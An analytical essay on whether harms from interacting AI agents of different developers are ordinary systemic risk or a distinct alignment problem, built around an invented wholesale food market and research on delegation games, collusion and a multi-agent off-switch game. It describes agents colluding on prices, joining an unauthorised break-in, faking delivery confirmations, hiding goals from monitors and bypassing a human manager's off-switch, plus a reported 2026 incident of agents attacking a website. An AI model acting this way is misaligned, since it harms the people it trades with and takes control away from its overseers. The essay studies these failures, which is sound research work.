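# Is the risk from interacting AI agents of different developers a distinct alignment problem or ordinary systemic risk?

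## The dispute and the terms it uses

Companies have begun to use AI agents for work such as answering customers, writing software and processing claims. These agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. Several companies train such models, and agents that run on different companies' models increasingly interact. Each developer tests its own model but can't test it against every agent it may meet, and some harms arise only when agents interact. For example, prices can rise together, or an error can pass from one firm's agent to another's. Researchers and regulators disagree about what sort of problem this is. One view is that it is systemic risk of a kind familiar from banking, which can be handled through regulation, technical standards and gradual adoption. The other is that it is a distinct alignment problem, which remains even when every developer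 has done its work well.

### Agents and how they come to meet

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a web search or a payment, and feeds the results back as text. The loop allows an agent to notice that one approach has failed and try another, which a chatbot that answers once cannot do.

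An agent has a developer, which trains the model, a deployer, which puts the agent to work, and a principal, the person, group or organisation it acts for. When a travel firm runs an agent that books flights for a customer, the firm is the deployer and the customer is the principal. A supermarket chain that uses an agent to buy its own stock is both. EU law uses "provider" for roughly the developer's role, though in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the AI Act the term also covers a company that has a system built for it and puts its own name on the result.

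Two agents interact when one can affect what the other does or knows. They may exchange messages or call each other's software, but an agent that edits a shared codebase also affects every agent that later reads it, even if they never communicate. Online marketplaces bring agents of many firms together under one operator's rules. Messaging protocols let them exchange offers, and payment systems, identity registries and reputation scores can be added. Agents can also meet by accident, as when a company builds an assistant for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead. Reid and colleagues warn that the company may still believe it controls the whole system when it controls only half of it.

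In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely build systems in which agents coordinate by design. When outward-facing systems do chain several agents, one usually hands the task to the next, and often only one is active at a time. Consumers are adopting agents faster because they don't need a compliance department's approval, and their agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' services. This evidence is thin because it comes from conversations with selected marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, for which the report thanks ten people. Reid and colleagues present it as a snapshot and make no forecast. Much of the dispute therefore concerns a situation that is still developing.

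An invented wholesale market in tinned food illustrates the terms. A retailer's purchasing agent runs on developer A's model and has instructions to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. Four suppliers each have a pricing agent, three of them on developer B's model and one on A's. A shipper's booking agent runs on developer C's model and sells space on lorries. All six agents trade on a platform run by a separate company, where they exchange quotes in plain text, read one another's posted prices and pay through the platform's accounts. Developer B can test how copies of its own model price against each other, but it does not know what instructions the retailer has given its purchasing agent or what C will change in its next release.

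### Alignment, systemic risk and safety cases

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developer or principal intends, judged against a target fixed in advance. If the target could be chosen afterwards, anyone could call every bad outcome misalignment. A supplier's pricing agent that seeks the best lawful price for the supplier is aligned with that supplier, even though the retailer would like it to behave differently, because the retailer is not its principal. A group of agents is collectively aligned if their joint behaviour meets a target fixed in advance, whether or not each agent is individually aligned.

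Systemic risk is an older idea that comes from finance. EU legislators defined it in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to oversee the financial system. In the current wording, it is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2009) distinguished three forms. The first is contagion, in which trouble at one institution spreads, as when one bank's failure brings down another that had seemed solvent. The second is a common shock, in which one outside event hits many institutions at the same time. The third is the unravelling of imbalances that have built up over years.

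All three have counterparts in the wholesale market. An error could spread if a wrong delivery date from the shipper's agent led the purchasing agent to over-order, and the pricing agents mistook the extra orders for rising demand. The three pricing agents on B's model could all misread the same customs notice on the same morning. Or every firm could slowly run down its stocks because its agent has learned that replacements arrive overnight, and then one night the replacements could fail to arrive.

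These mechanisms can also occur outside finance. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) apply the term "systemic risk" to any combination of people and technology. They count an event as systemic if it badly impairs the system or seriously damages a society's values or assets. They add that the form of the risk depends on the domain. A computer virus that stops a power network causes an immediate blackout, whereas a gas network under the same attack still has gas in its pipes. For interacting agents, then, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working because failures spread or occur together.

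The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3(65), as published by the European Commission, it is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market or matters such as public health and security, and that can spread at scale along the value chain. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. According to the copy of Article 51 at ai-act-law.eu, EU law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that applies to each model separately.

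The two senses do not always cover the same cases. Suppose that A's, B's and C's models all fall short of the Act's standard, and that their agents together halt a region's food deliveries. An economist would call this a systemic failure, but it would probably not count under Article 3(65), because no single model's exceptional capabilities caused it. By contrast, a single very capable model that helps criminals attack hospital computers could meet the Act's definition even if no two agents interact. Article 3 does mention interaction between AI systems, but in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as one way a system may come to operate outside its intended purpose.

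A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A developer writing one for its own model can include other developers' agents only as part of the environment it assumes.

### Three ways to fail together

The most widely used vocabulary for failures between agents comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

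Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. The purchasing agent and the booking agent are both trying to get the pallets to the warehouse on Tuesday, but they fail because each has a different date recorded for that Tuesday. Hammond and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a driving simulation. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen on real roads. They do establish that two agents can fail as a pair even when each is competent by its own standards.

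Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. It covers any outcome that leaves room to make one party better off without making another worse off, including war and an overfished lake. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. In the wholesale market, the four pricing agents might each block-book every lorry as a precaution, and half the lorries would leave empty. Hammond and colleagues also cite a test by Piatti and others in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. The test was a simulation using 2024 models, so the result does not establish how agents behave today.

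Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when the pricing agents keep prices high at the retailer's expense. In law and economics, the word usually implies secrecy and often a broken rule. Hammond and colleagues use it more loosely for machines, because intent is hard to ascribe to a simple pricing program, and explicit agreement is hard to distinguish from tacit accommodation when the parties can signal in ways that people do not. The developer need not intend the result, since an agent can learn that colluding works to its advantage.

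Progress in AI may affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' objectives, which more skilled agents pursue more effectively. The scheme deliberately leaves out correlated failures, in which agents make the same mistake at once without any fault in their objectives, as when the three pricing agents on B's model misread the same customs notice. Hammond and colleagues discuss these separately, under the conditions that make a group of agents fragile.

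### Who governs the meeting place

The options for dealing with a failure depend on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their permissions, and can inspect or switch off any of them. An example is a retailer whose purchasing agent communicates only with the retailer's own warehouse agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from an intermediary. Each organisation still governs only its own agents, and trust between them depends on the shared rules. In the wholesale market, these rules are the platform's terms. Open environments have no central authority. Agents there should distrust strangers and verify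 each transaction, and any order comes from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. If the purchasing agent leaves the platform to buy from an unknown seller on the web, the retailer has entered the open tier, even if none of its staff noticed. Each tier keeps the risks of the previous one and adds new ones, while any single deployer can do less to remedy them.

The tiers are based on who deploys the agents, while the dispute is about who develops the models, and these boundaries need not coincide. One retailer may run agents on models from developers A, B and C entirely within its own systems. Those agents interact across developers, but the retailer can test the exact combination it uses and shut it down. Two rival suppliers may also have agents that run on the same model and interact outside either company's systems. The hard cases are those in which the interacting agents have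 both different deployers and different developers, as in the wholesale market.

### The two positions

Those who regard the risk as ordinary argue that it resembles problems institutions already manage. Competition authorities deal with price-fixing, and contract law covers a missed delivery. Block-booked lorries are an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, for which economists have long proposed fees, rules and liability. None of these remedies requires knowing what a trader is thinking. The closest thing to an official statement of this view comes from finance. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, examines how features of AI affect the known sources of systemic risk. Their summary in World Commerce Review, *AI and systemic risk*, describes the task as identifying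 market failures and externalities and working out what they imply for financial regulation. The board's announcement, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), calls the recommended approach measured, with possible adjustments to the rules for financial firms. The report is about the financial system, not agents of different developers in general. The wider case draws on arguments such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's for treating AI as a "normal technology", which spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

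Hammond and colleagues hold that the risk is distinct because the dangers of many interacting agents differ from those of single agents and of less advanced technology, and work on either will not necessarily remove them. If each agent faithfully serves its own principal and the principals' interests diverge, that faithfulness can itself cause conflict. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. A group of agents may also acquire capabilities or goals that none of its members has, and examining the members individually, however thoroughly, will miss them. On this view, even if every developer has a sound safety case, those cases do not establish that the agents are safe together. The report has 44 authors but carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so it is better evidence that researchers take the position seriously than that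 all 44 hold it.

Reid and colleagues take a position between the two. They think organisations can extend much of what they already do with fallible employees and suppliers, such as narrow permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on business partners. They consider other failures new. Agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, a flaw in one specification recurs in every copy, and the threat of dismissal does not deter a program that exists for an hour. Messages between agents may also drift into forms that people cannot read. But showing that these failures are new does not settle the dispute, because a failure can get past every existing control even when no agent had the wrong goals. Whether such a failure belongs to alignment depends on how one defines an alignment problem.

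## What would make the risk a distinct alignment problem

People who call the risk distinct or ordinary are often answering different questions. Some ask what the agents did wrong. Others ask what risk would remain if developers aligned every model, whether existing regulation would work, or whether anyone is in a position to act. A harm can look ordinary on one question and new on another, so each question needs its own test.

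### Four tests

The cause test is whether the harm requires an agent to act against its principal's intention. If a supplier's pricing agent leaks the supplier's lowest acceptable price to a rival, the supplier has a straightforward alignment problem. If shops run out of stock even though every agent does what its principal wants, the harm comes from how the agents' actions combine.

The counterfactual test is whether the harm would vanish if every agent were perfectly aligned with its own principal, the person it acts for. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize this test in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents affect one another. Control fails when an agent does not act on its principal's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents do not work well together. The paper measures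 an agent's individual alignment by putting its preferences and its principal's on a common scale and subtracting half the distance between them from 1, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. Capability is measured separately, as the agent's skill at satisfying its own preferences given what the others do.

Their example has two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car that has the road to itself scores 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront road. If both cars take the same road, each scores 3 on the autobahn or 0 on the beachfront road. Suppose that the passengers want exactly what their cars want. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one had taken the beachfront road, the average would have been 4. The passengers therefore do worse on average than they could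 have, even though both cars are perfectly aligned and perfectly rational.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large, even when two players have two actions each and the game has only one equilibrium (an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy). So perfect control of each agent is not enough in general. The proof does not show how often real agents face such a game, which is an empirical question.

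The remedy test is whether known tools, such as fines, standards, trading halts and supervision, can work without knowledge of the agents' goals. A trading halt stops every order, whatever the agent's goal. A fine works less directly. It gives a supplier a reason to change its agent's instructions, which helps only if the agent follows them. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for studying how rules of interaction produce collective harm, cites evidence that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, while outside enforcement can reduce it.

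The ownership test is whether any one party has both the information and the power to prevent the harm. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) usually gives this role to the operator of the platform where agents meet. The operator can cap allocations if some agents monopolise scarce slots, and can audit a group of agents as a whole if they coordinate to get round a safety filter. On the open web there may be no such operator. The lack of an owner is not enough to show that the risk is a distinct alignment problem, because an overfished lake often has no owner either.

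### Five cases from the wholesale market

Suppose the market in tinned food now has many retailers, each with a purchasing agent. One morning a port authority warns of a possible closure, and all the purchasing agents cancel their standing orders within a minute. Over the following month, the suppliers' pricing agents converge on the same prices, well above cost. A retailer's agent and a supplier's agent, both told to book the same lorry for Tuesday, spend a night cancelling each other's bookings. Another supplier's agent joins several others in breaking into the platform's records of rival bids, although it recognises that nobody authorised this. Finally, the shipper's agent, which runs on developer C's model, sees agents on A's model win business by faking delivery confirmations and starts to do the same.

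| Case | Cause: must an agent act against its principal? | Counterfactual: would perfect individual alignment end it? | Remedy: do known tools work without knowledge of goals? | Ownership: can one party see it and stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All purchasing agents cancel at once | No. Each protects its own retailer. | No. Loyal agents that read the same warning would still cancel together. | Yes. A pause on cancellations works whatever the agents' reasons. | Yes. The platform sees the rush and can halt it. |
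| Pricing agents match prices | No. Each supplier welcomes the higher price. | No. Greater loyalty to suppliers might make it worse. | Mostly. Limits on what sellers can see don't depend on goals, though proof of an agreement might. | Divided. The platform sees the prices but may profit from them. A competition authority has power but no live data. |
| Agents undo each other's bookings | No, if each does as its principal told it. | Partly. An agent that understood its principal's purpose would stop and ask, but the orders would still clash. | Yes. The shipper can lock a booking or limit changes. | Yes. The shipper runs the booking system. |
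| An agent joins an act it knows to be unauthorised | Yes. | Yes. No agent would join, and there would be nothing to join. | Partly. Narrow permissions limit the damage, but an agent that hides its plans may escape supervision. | Usually not. Each deployer controls its own agent, and nobody sees the whole plan. |
| Misbehaviour passes from A's agents to C's | Yes. The shipper did not want faked confirmations. | Yes, but every developer would have to succeed. | Partly. Cutting the connection stops the spread once someone has noticed it. | No. C cannot control the example that A's agents set. |

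The mass cancellation is an ordinary systemic risk by the cause, remedy and ownership tests. The ownership result depends on the market's rules, so it could change even if the agents stayed the same. If the retailers bought from suppliers directly, nobody could pause all the cancellations at once.

Whether the booking war is an alignment failure depends on what "aligned" means. An agent that follows the letter of its order may keep rebooking until morning and run up fees that no one wanted. If being aligned means serving the principal's purpose, that agent is misaligned. Perfect alignment in this sense would end the waste, but there would still be only one lorry.

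Price matching divides the two camps most clearly, because no agent is disloyal and better individual alignment would not help. Akbir, in *Why multi-agent safety is important*, an undated forum post written with critiques from Robert Kirk, takes results of this kind as the reason for a separate line of research, since problems remain even after single agents are aligned. An economist could take the same fact as proof that the fault lies in the market rather than the agents. They seem to disagree but can both be right, because Akbir is asking whether the risk is distinct from single-agent alignment, while the economist is asking whether it is distinct from market failure.

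The break-in is an alignment failure under the cause test. A similar real case occurred in 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the act was out of scope but continued because its peers were doing it. Those agents all belonged to one developer. Ordinary security measures still apply to such cases, since a locked database keeps agents out whether their goals are good or bad. The remedy and cause tests therefore give different answers.

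Akbir describes a possible way for misbehaviour to spread. An agent starts out nearly aligned, with a small margin of error around what its developer wants. It meets another agent that does better at some task, for example by producing more energy while damaging the environment. Because it cannot tell from the outside that the other agent's aims are bad, it copies the method, and its margin of error shifts. The other agent may then copy it, and both drift further without any retraining. One developer's small error could therefore matter more because of another developer's large one. This is a thought experiment, and it depends on agents that learn from one another after release. It also begins with agents that are only nearly aligned, so it does not show that perfectly aligned agents would drift.

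The cause and counterfactual tests together make it hard to call the risk a "distinct alignment problem". If a harm requires a disloyal agent, perfect loyalty would prevent it, so it belongs to the familiar problem of aligning single agents, even if interaction makes it worse. Other harms can occur even when every agent is aligned with its principal. These can be a separate alignment problem only if something other than a single agent can be misaligned, and the natural candidate is the group.

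### Großmann's argument that alignment does not compose

A property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member does. A lorryload of nut-free pallets is nut-free, but a lorryload of pallets that are each light enough for a forklift may be too heavy for it to lift. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment, like lightness, is not compositional, so a group of agents may be misaligned even if each agent is aligned.

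Großmann requires the target of alignment to be fixed in advance, so a bad outcome alone does not prove misalignment. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given what was known at the time, the system might well have been aligned, and harm that Transformers caused decades later would not change that. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what a person could have known when acting. A misaligned system may also happen to do no damage. In the wholesale market, empty shelves are therefore not evidence that any particular agent is misaligned.

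The next premise is that a model's alignment can justify its release only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems, because release brings such interaction. This seems right for any agent that trades or negotiates, but it matters less for a model that only summarises documents for one office.

Großmann then argues that agents do not reliably stay aligned after this contact. He cites, among other experiments, one by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They ran groups of 50 agents on Gemma 3, a Google model, and repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought, and asked for its own view. On one pair of opposed opinions about gender, groups that began evenly split consistently settled on the same side, but groups that began with a large enough majority for the other side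 settled there instead. The "misalignment" is a departure from the group's default opinion, not from anything a principal had asked for.

The other main experiment, reported by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, is closer to a business setting. It gave consultancy and software tasks to single agents and to teams, in which one agent made a first proposal and others with different specialisms improved it. On average, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but refusals did not account for the whole gap. According to Großmann, the models had all been trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, so this result concerns how agents work together rather than how different developers' agents interact.

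Großmann concedes that these and the other studies he cites use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a serious gap, because the experiments may have brought out flaws the agents already had instead of showing aligned agents producing a misaligned group. Sourbut and colleagues close the gap in theory with a proof that assumes perfect alignment from the start. Their counterexample is enough to refute the claim that individual alignment always secures a good joint result, but it doesn't show that the failure is common.

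Großmann concludes from this that if a group needs its own guarantee, the guarantee for its members does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions and when incentives change, so alignment has to be established again at each level.

The conclusion follows, but it does not settle the dispute, because defenders of the ordinary view can accept every step of the argument. The retailer's agent and the supplier's agent answer to different principals, so there was no reason to expect them to jointly meet a third target, such as competitive prices. Four human sales managers can likewise each serve their own firm faithfully and still keep prices high between them. Societies deal with this through competition law, without trying to make the managers more loyal.

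Großmann agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions mediate the effects of AI, but adds that institutions change in response to AI and can create new systemic risks as they do. He wants society to watch continuously for harm and become more resilient to it rather than wait for a final solution to alignment, and he does not ask for a larger alignment programme.

### Whether a group can be misaligned

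A critic may reply that if every bad collective outcome is "misalignment", the word no longer means anything. Traffic jams and bank runs would both qualify. Großmann also warns that misalignment could become a catch-all explanation for failure.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, offer a way to test the objection. Alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should say what is supposed to be aligned, and with what. They find at least three ideals behind current usage:

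- Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want it to do.
- Social judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance means that a system does not pursue undesirable aims in the world, with the loss of human control as the main fear.

Price matching is a failure of social judiciousness because it makes food more expensive. It is not a failure of task reliability if the agents do what their developer and the suppliers want, and it has little to do with takeover. The critic's objection is strong against the ideal of social judiciousness when nobody has said in advance which trends are undesirable.

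The term "collective alignment" has content if someone names the group and the target beforehand, because a claim that the group is misaligned can then turn out false. Suppose the platform's terms say that average prices must stay within 5 per cent of an agreed benchmark and that agents may cancel no more than a tenth of standing orders in any hour. If the pricing agents then raise prices by 20 per cent, the group is collectively misaligned, even though each agent served its supplier faithfully. If a flood empties the shelves but both limits hold, the group is not misaligned.

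The harder problem is deciding who may set the target. A company that runs all the agents can set it for itself. The operator of a shared platform can also set it, although it may prefer high prices if it earns a commission on sales. In open environments, no one has the authority to set it, and "collectively aligned" has no agreed meaning. Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. He finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but points out that people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair.

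Sourbut and colleagues use the term more narrowly, calling players perfectly collectively aligned only if they have identical preferences. Buyers and sellers could never meet that standard, since one side wants a lower price and the other a higher one. But a market can still meet a target for its joint results, and that is the sense of the term that matters for agents with different principals.

### The position that it is both

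If groups of agents can be misaligned, the risk may be a real alignment problem whose remedies are mostly institutional. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) states this position most clearly. It argues that agents can collude even when each faithfully pursues its assigned goal, and that audits of single agents will not reveal this. It concludes that researchers should study less which training makes a model comply and more which surroundings make compliance the agent's best choice.

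They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. In the wholesale market, such a map might let each pricing agent see its own sales but not its rivals' live prices, and automatically charge a supplier when its prices move in step with the others', all without changing the agents' training. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues make the related point that engineers choose how agents communicate, in what order they act and what they remember, so engineers can change these rules if a harmful pattern depends on them.

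*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) also holds that collective alignment depends on the institutions that govern agents' interactions as well as on the models. It treats institutions as part of what gives a group its abilities, and argues that people must keep legitimate authority over the group's objectives and acceptable risks. It proposes that researchers run experiments to compare institutional arrangements, which suggests that much remains to be learned about which ones work.

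This position fits the price-matching case well but is less secure for the break-in. Pierucci and colleagues also argue that capable models may acquire hidden goals, treat safety rules as non-binding and deceive the people who oversee them. But a system of rewards and penalties relies on predicting what an agent will respond to. An agent with a goal its designers have not discovered may accept the penalty or look for a way round the monitor. Institutions can restrict such an agent by denying it access, but they may not be able to steer it with incentives. The "both" position therefore still requires work on individual models, and more of it as agents become better at concealment.

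### What the label changes

How the risk is classified affects which organisations work on it. Ordinary systemic risk falls naturally to competition authorities, financial supervisors and platform operators, whereas developers' safety teams and funders of safety research have a stronger claim to an alignment problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that tensions between AI safety and AI ethics already influence which risks governments, firms and researchers prioritise.

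Researchers who work across both fields can give little attention to a subject that belongs partly to each. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers from the two fields, up to July 2025, and found only 163 that substantially engaged with the other field or combined the two sets of concerns. Six of those addressed the theme that the safety of individual systems does not establish collective safety, which made it the rarest of 15 themes. That count excludes work that stays within one field, and the survey lists collusion among agents as a concern found mostly in safety research. A language model also sorted the papers into themes, and no human independently checked the sorting. The result is therefore evidence of a gap between the fields, but a poor measure of the total amount of research.

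Collective alignment would also have to be tested differently. An ordinary alignment audit examines one model, usually before release and at its developer's expense. An audit of collective alignment has to examine a particular mixture of agents under particular rules, which only a platform operator or a regulator with access to the platform may be able to assemble. Vague legal wording makes it easy to order the wrong kind of audit. Jha and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but does not distinguish between kinds of alignment when it deals with audits. An auditor could check a model for demographic bias, or for the ability to copy itself, and claim to have examined its alignment, though neither check would reveal whether three suppliers' agents raise prices together.

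Accountability is the most contested of these issues. Lee and colleagues argue that the collective patterns of simple trading algorithms belong to the firms that run them, because the algorithms only carry out strategies that people wrote. They think this changes as agents make more of their own decisions, and want researchers to study societies of such agents as a subject in their own right. But studying these societies separately does not necessarily mean that someone new is responsible for them, since employers already answer for many employee decisions that they did not specify in advance. Großmann holds that those who deploy agents, enable their actions or supply them with resources should remain identifiable and accountable for the consequences.

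On that principle, the suppliers would answer for the matched prices, along with the platform if its design encouraged them. It is less clear whether Developer B should answer for them too. Its model did what each supplier asked, which is a reason not to blame B. But B may be the only party that knows three competing suppliers use the same model, and the only one able to test how copies of that model set prices when they compete. Calling the risk "ordinary" could let B ignore what it knows, while calling it "alignment" could let the suppliers blame B for prices they willingly profited from.

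## How far a developer's safety case can cover other developers' agents

A developer's safety case can cover other developers' agents only through assumptions about them. How much the case can establish therefore depends on whether the developer can support those assumptions, and on whether a group of agents is safe when each has a sound safety case of its own.

### A safety case for the purchasing agent

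A safety case starts with a claim, uses an argument to divide it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. If the case rests on a false assumption about the environment, the original claim can be wrong even if every test was sound.

Suppose developer A writes a case for using its model as the retailer's purchasing agent in the tinned-food market. A very short version might look like this:

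| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a retailer uses this model to buy stock on the platform, the agent does not spend beyond its instructions or deceive sellers. |
| Argument | The agent follows spending instructions. It stays honest when sellers put it under pressure. If it makes a mistake, the platform blocks any payment above the retailer's limit. |
| Evidence | Records of 10,000 simulated purchases, attempts by A's staff to trick the agent, and a test of the payment block. |
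| Assumptions about the environment | The payment block keeps working. The retailer's instructions are lawful. **Sellers' agents behave like the ones in the simulated purchases.** |

A can check the payment block and write conditions into its contract with the retailer, but it has no comparable way to verify the assumption in bold. It can buy ordinary access to B's model and trade against it, but it cannot inspect how B trained the model or try unreleased versions. It does not know what instructions and tools each supplier has given its pricing agent. C can also replace the model behind the shipper's agent without telling anyone.

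A's own releases can also make the simulation less accurate, because the sellers' agents' behaviour in it depends partly on which version of A's model they were facing. If A releases a version that bargains harder, the sellers' agents may start to bluff more, and A's records of their behaviour will be out of date.

The retailer and the platform could supply some of the missing facts. For instance, the platform could require each supplier to disclose which model it uses. Without such help, A has to test the assumption itself or write a safety case that doesn't depend on it.

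### Counting the combinations

Suppose six developers each have four versions of their models in use, which makes 24 models. There are 15 ways to choose two developers and 16 ways to choose one version from each, so there are 240 pairs of models from different developers. There are 20 ways to choose three developers and 64 ways to choose one version from each, which gives 1,280 triples. If one developer adds a version, the new version can be paired with four versions from each of five rivals, which adds 20 pairs. It also adds 160 triples.

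Those numbers are manageable, since a computer could run 240 simulated negotiations overnight. But an agent also includes instructions and tools, and if deployers combine each model with only ten different sets of these, the 240 pairs become 24,000 and the 1,280 triples become 1.28 million. The list also goes out of date. If every developer replaces one version each quarter, 480 new pairs of models appear in a year.

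Testing need not be exhaustive, however, if most of the risk comes from a few types of behaviour. A seller's agent might bluff about its stock, stall, flood the buyer with messages, hide instructions in a quote or offer a secret deal. A could build one set of tests for each of these five types and run each set on its four versions. That takes 20 runs, compared with 80 if A tested every pairing of its versions with rival models, and the number stays the same when C releases a new model that behaves in familiar ways. Any workable testing scheme would probably operate this way.

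It does require the list of types to be nearly complete, and some harmful behaviour may appear only when two particular agents meet. The tests also have to measure what they are supposed to measure, and the evidence on that is discouraging even for single agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 sets of agent-safety tests and ran 12 models on four of them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between the four rankings of the models was 0.10, which is no better than chance. Four tests are a small sample, and they covered different risks, so a model could really handle one risk well and another badly. But two developers that used different tests as evidence could reach different conclusions.

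### When the parts are safe and the group is not

Even if every developer's assumptions were true, their safety cases might not combine into a case for the group. Hammond and colleagues give differential privacy as an example of a guarantee that does combine. It is a mathematical limit on how much a system's outputs can reveal about any one person, and if several systems each keep to such a limit, researchers can calculate how much they might reveal together. Hammond and colleagues say researchers understand much less about how fairness guarantees combine. Combining safety cases would require a rule like the one for differential privacy, but for the property the safety cases are meant to establish.

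Theorists have looked for such a rule for corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people stop or correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that has an action in mind but is unsure how much a human overseer would value it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the overseer decide. An overseer who judges perfectly will allow a useful action and stop a harmful one, so the agent never does worse by waiting.

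Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to two agents with one overseer. Their overseer makes mistakes, and β measures how error-prone it is. When β is 1, the overseer approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. Waiting now has a downside, because the overseer sometimes blocks a good action. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a lone agent does best to wait exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β), so it defers when it is unsure enough. With σ and β both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

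In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by an agent, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so its profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Either agent would wait if it were the only one, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. The table gives the profit agent 1 expects for the firm, then the profit agent 2 expects.

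| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents wait. Agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, so the only stable outcome is that both launch and bypass the manager. This happens because waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

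The margins here are thin, since 0.48 is just inside the limit of 0.5. Once agent 2 has launched, only the change its own campaign makes to the firm's profit matters to agent 1. Agent 1 expects a gain of about 0.38, but the limit for this less uncertain quantity is only 0.16. If each agent had expected 0.2 from its own campaign and −0.2 from the other's, agent 1 would have been exactly on the limit. Designers could keep agents corrigible by leaving a wider margin. The margin they need depends on what the other agent does and how the two actions combine, and the developer of one agent may know neither.

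Corrigibility carries over to a group of any size when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values, as with two campaigns that have separate budgets and customers. But even a small interaction can break this result. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution is 0.55, so it no longer waits when the other agent acts. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining values, but leave most of those results to a longer version of the paper.

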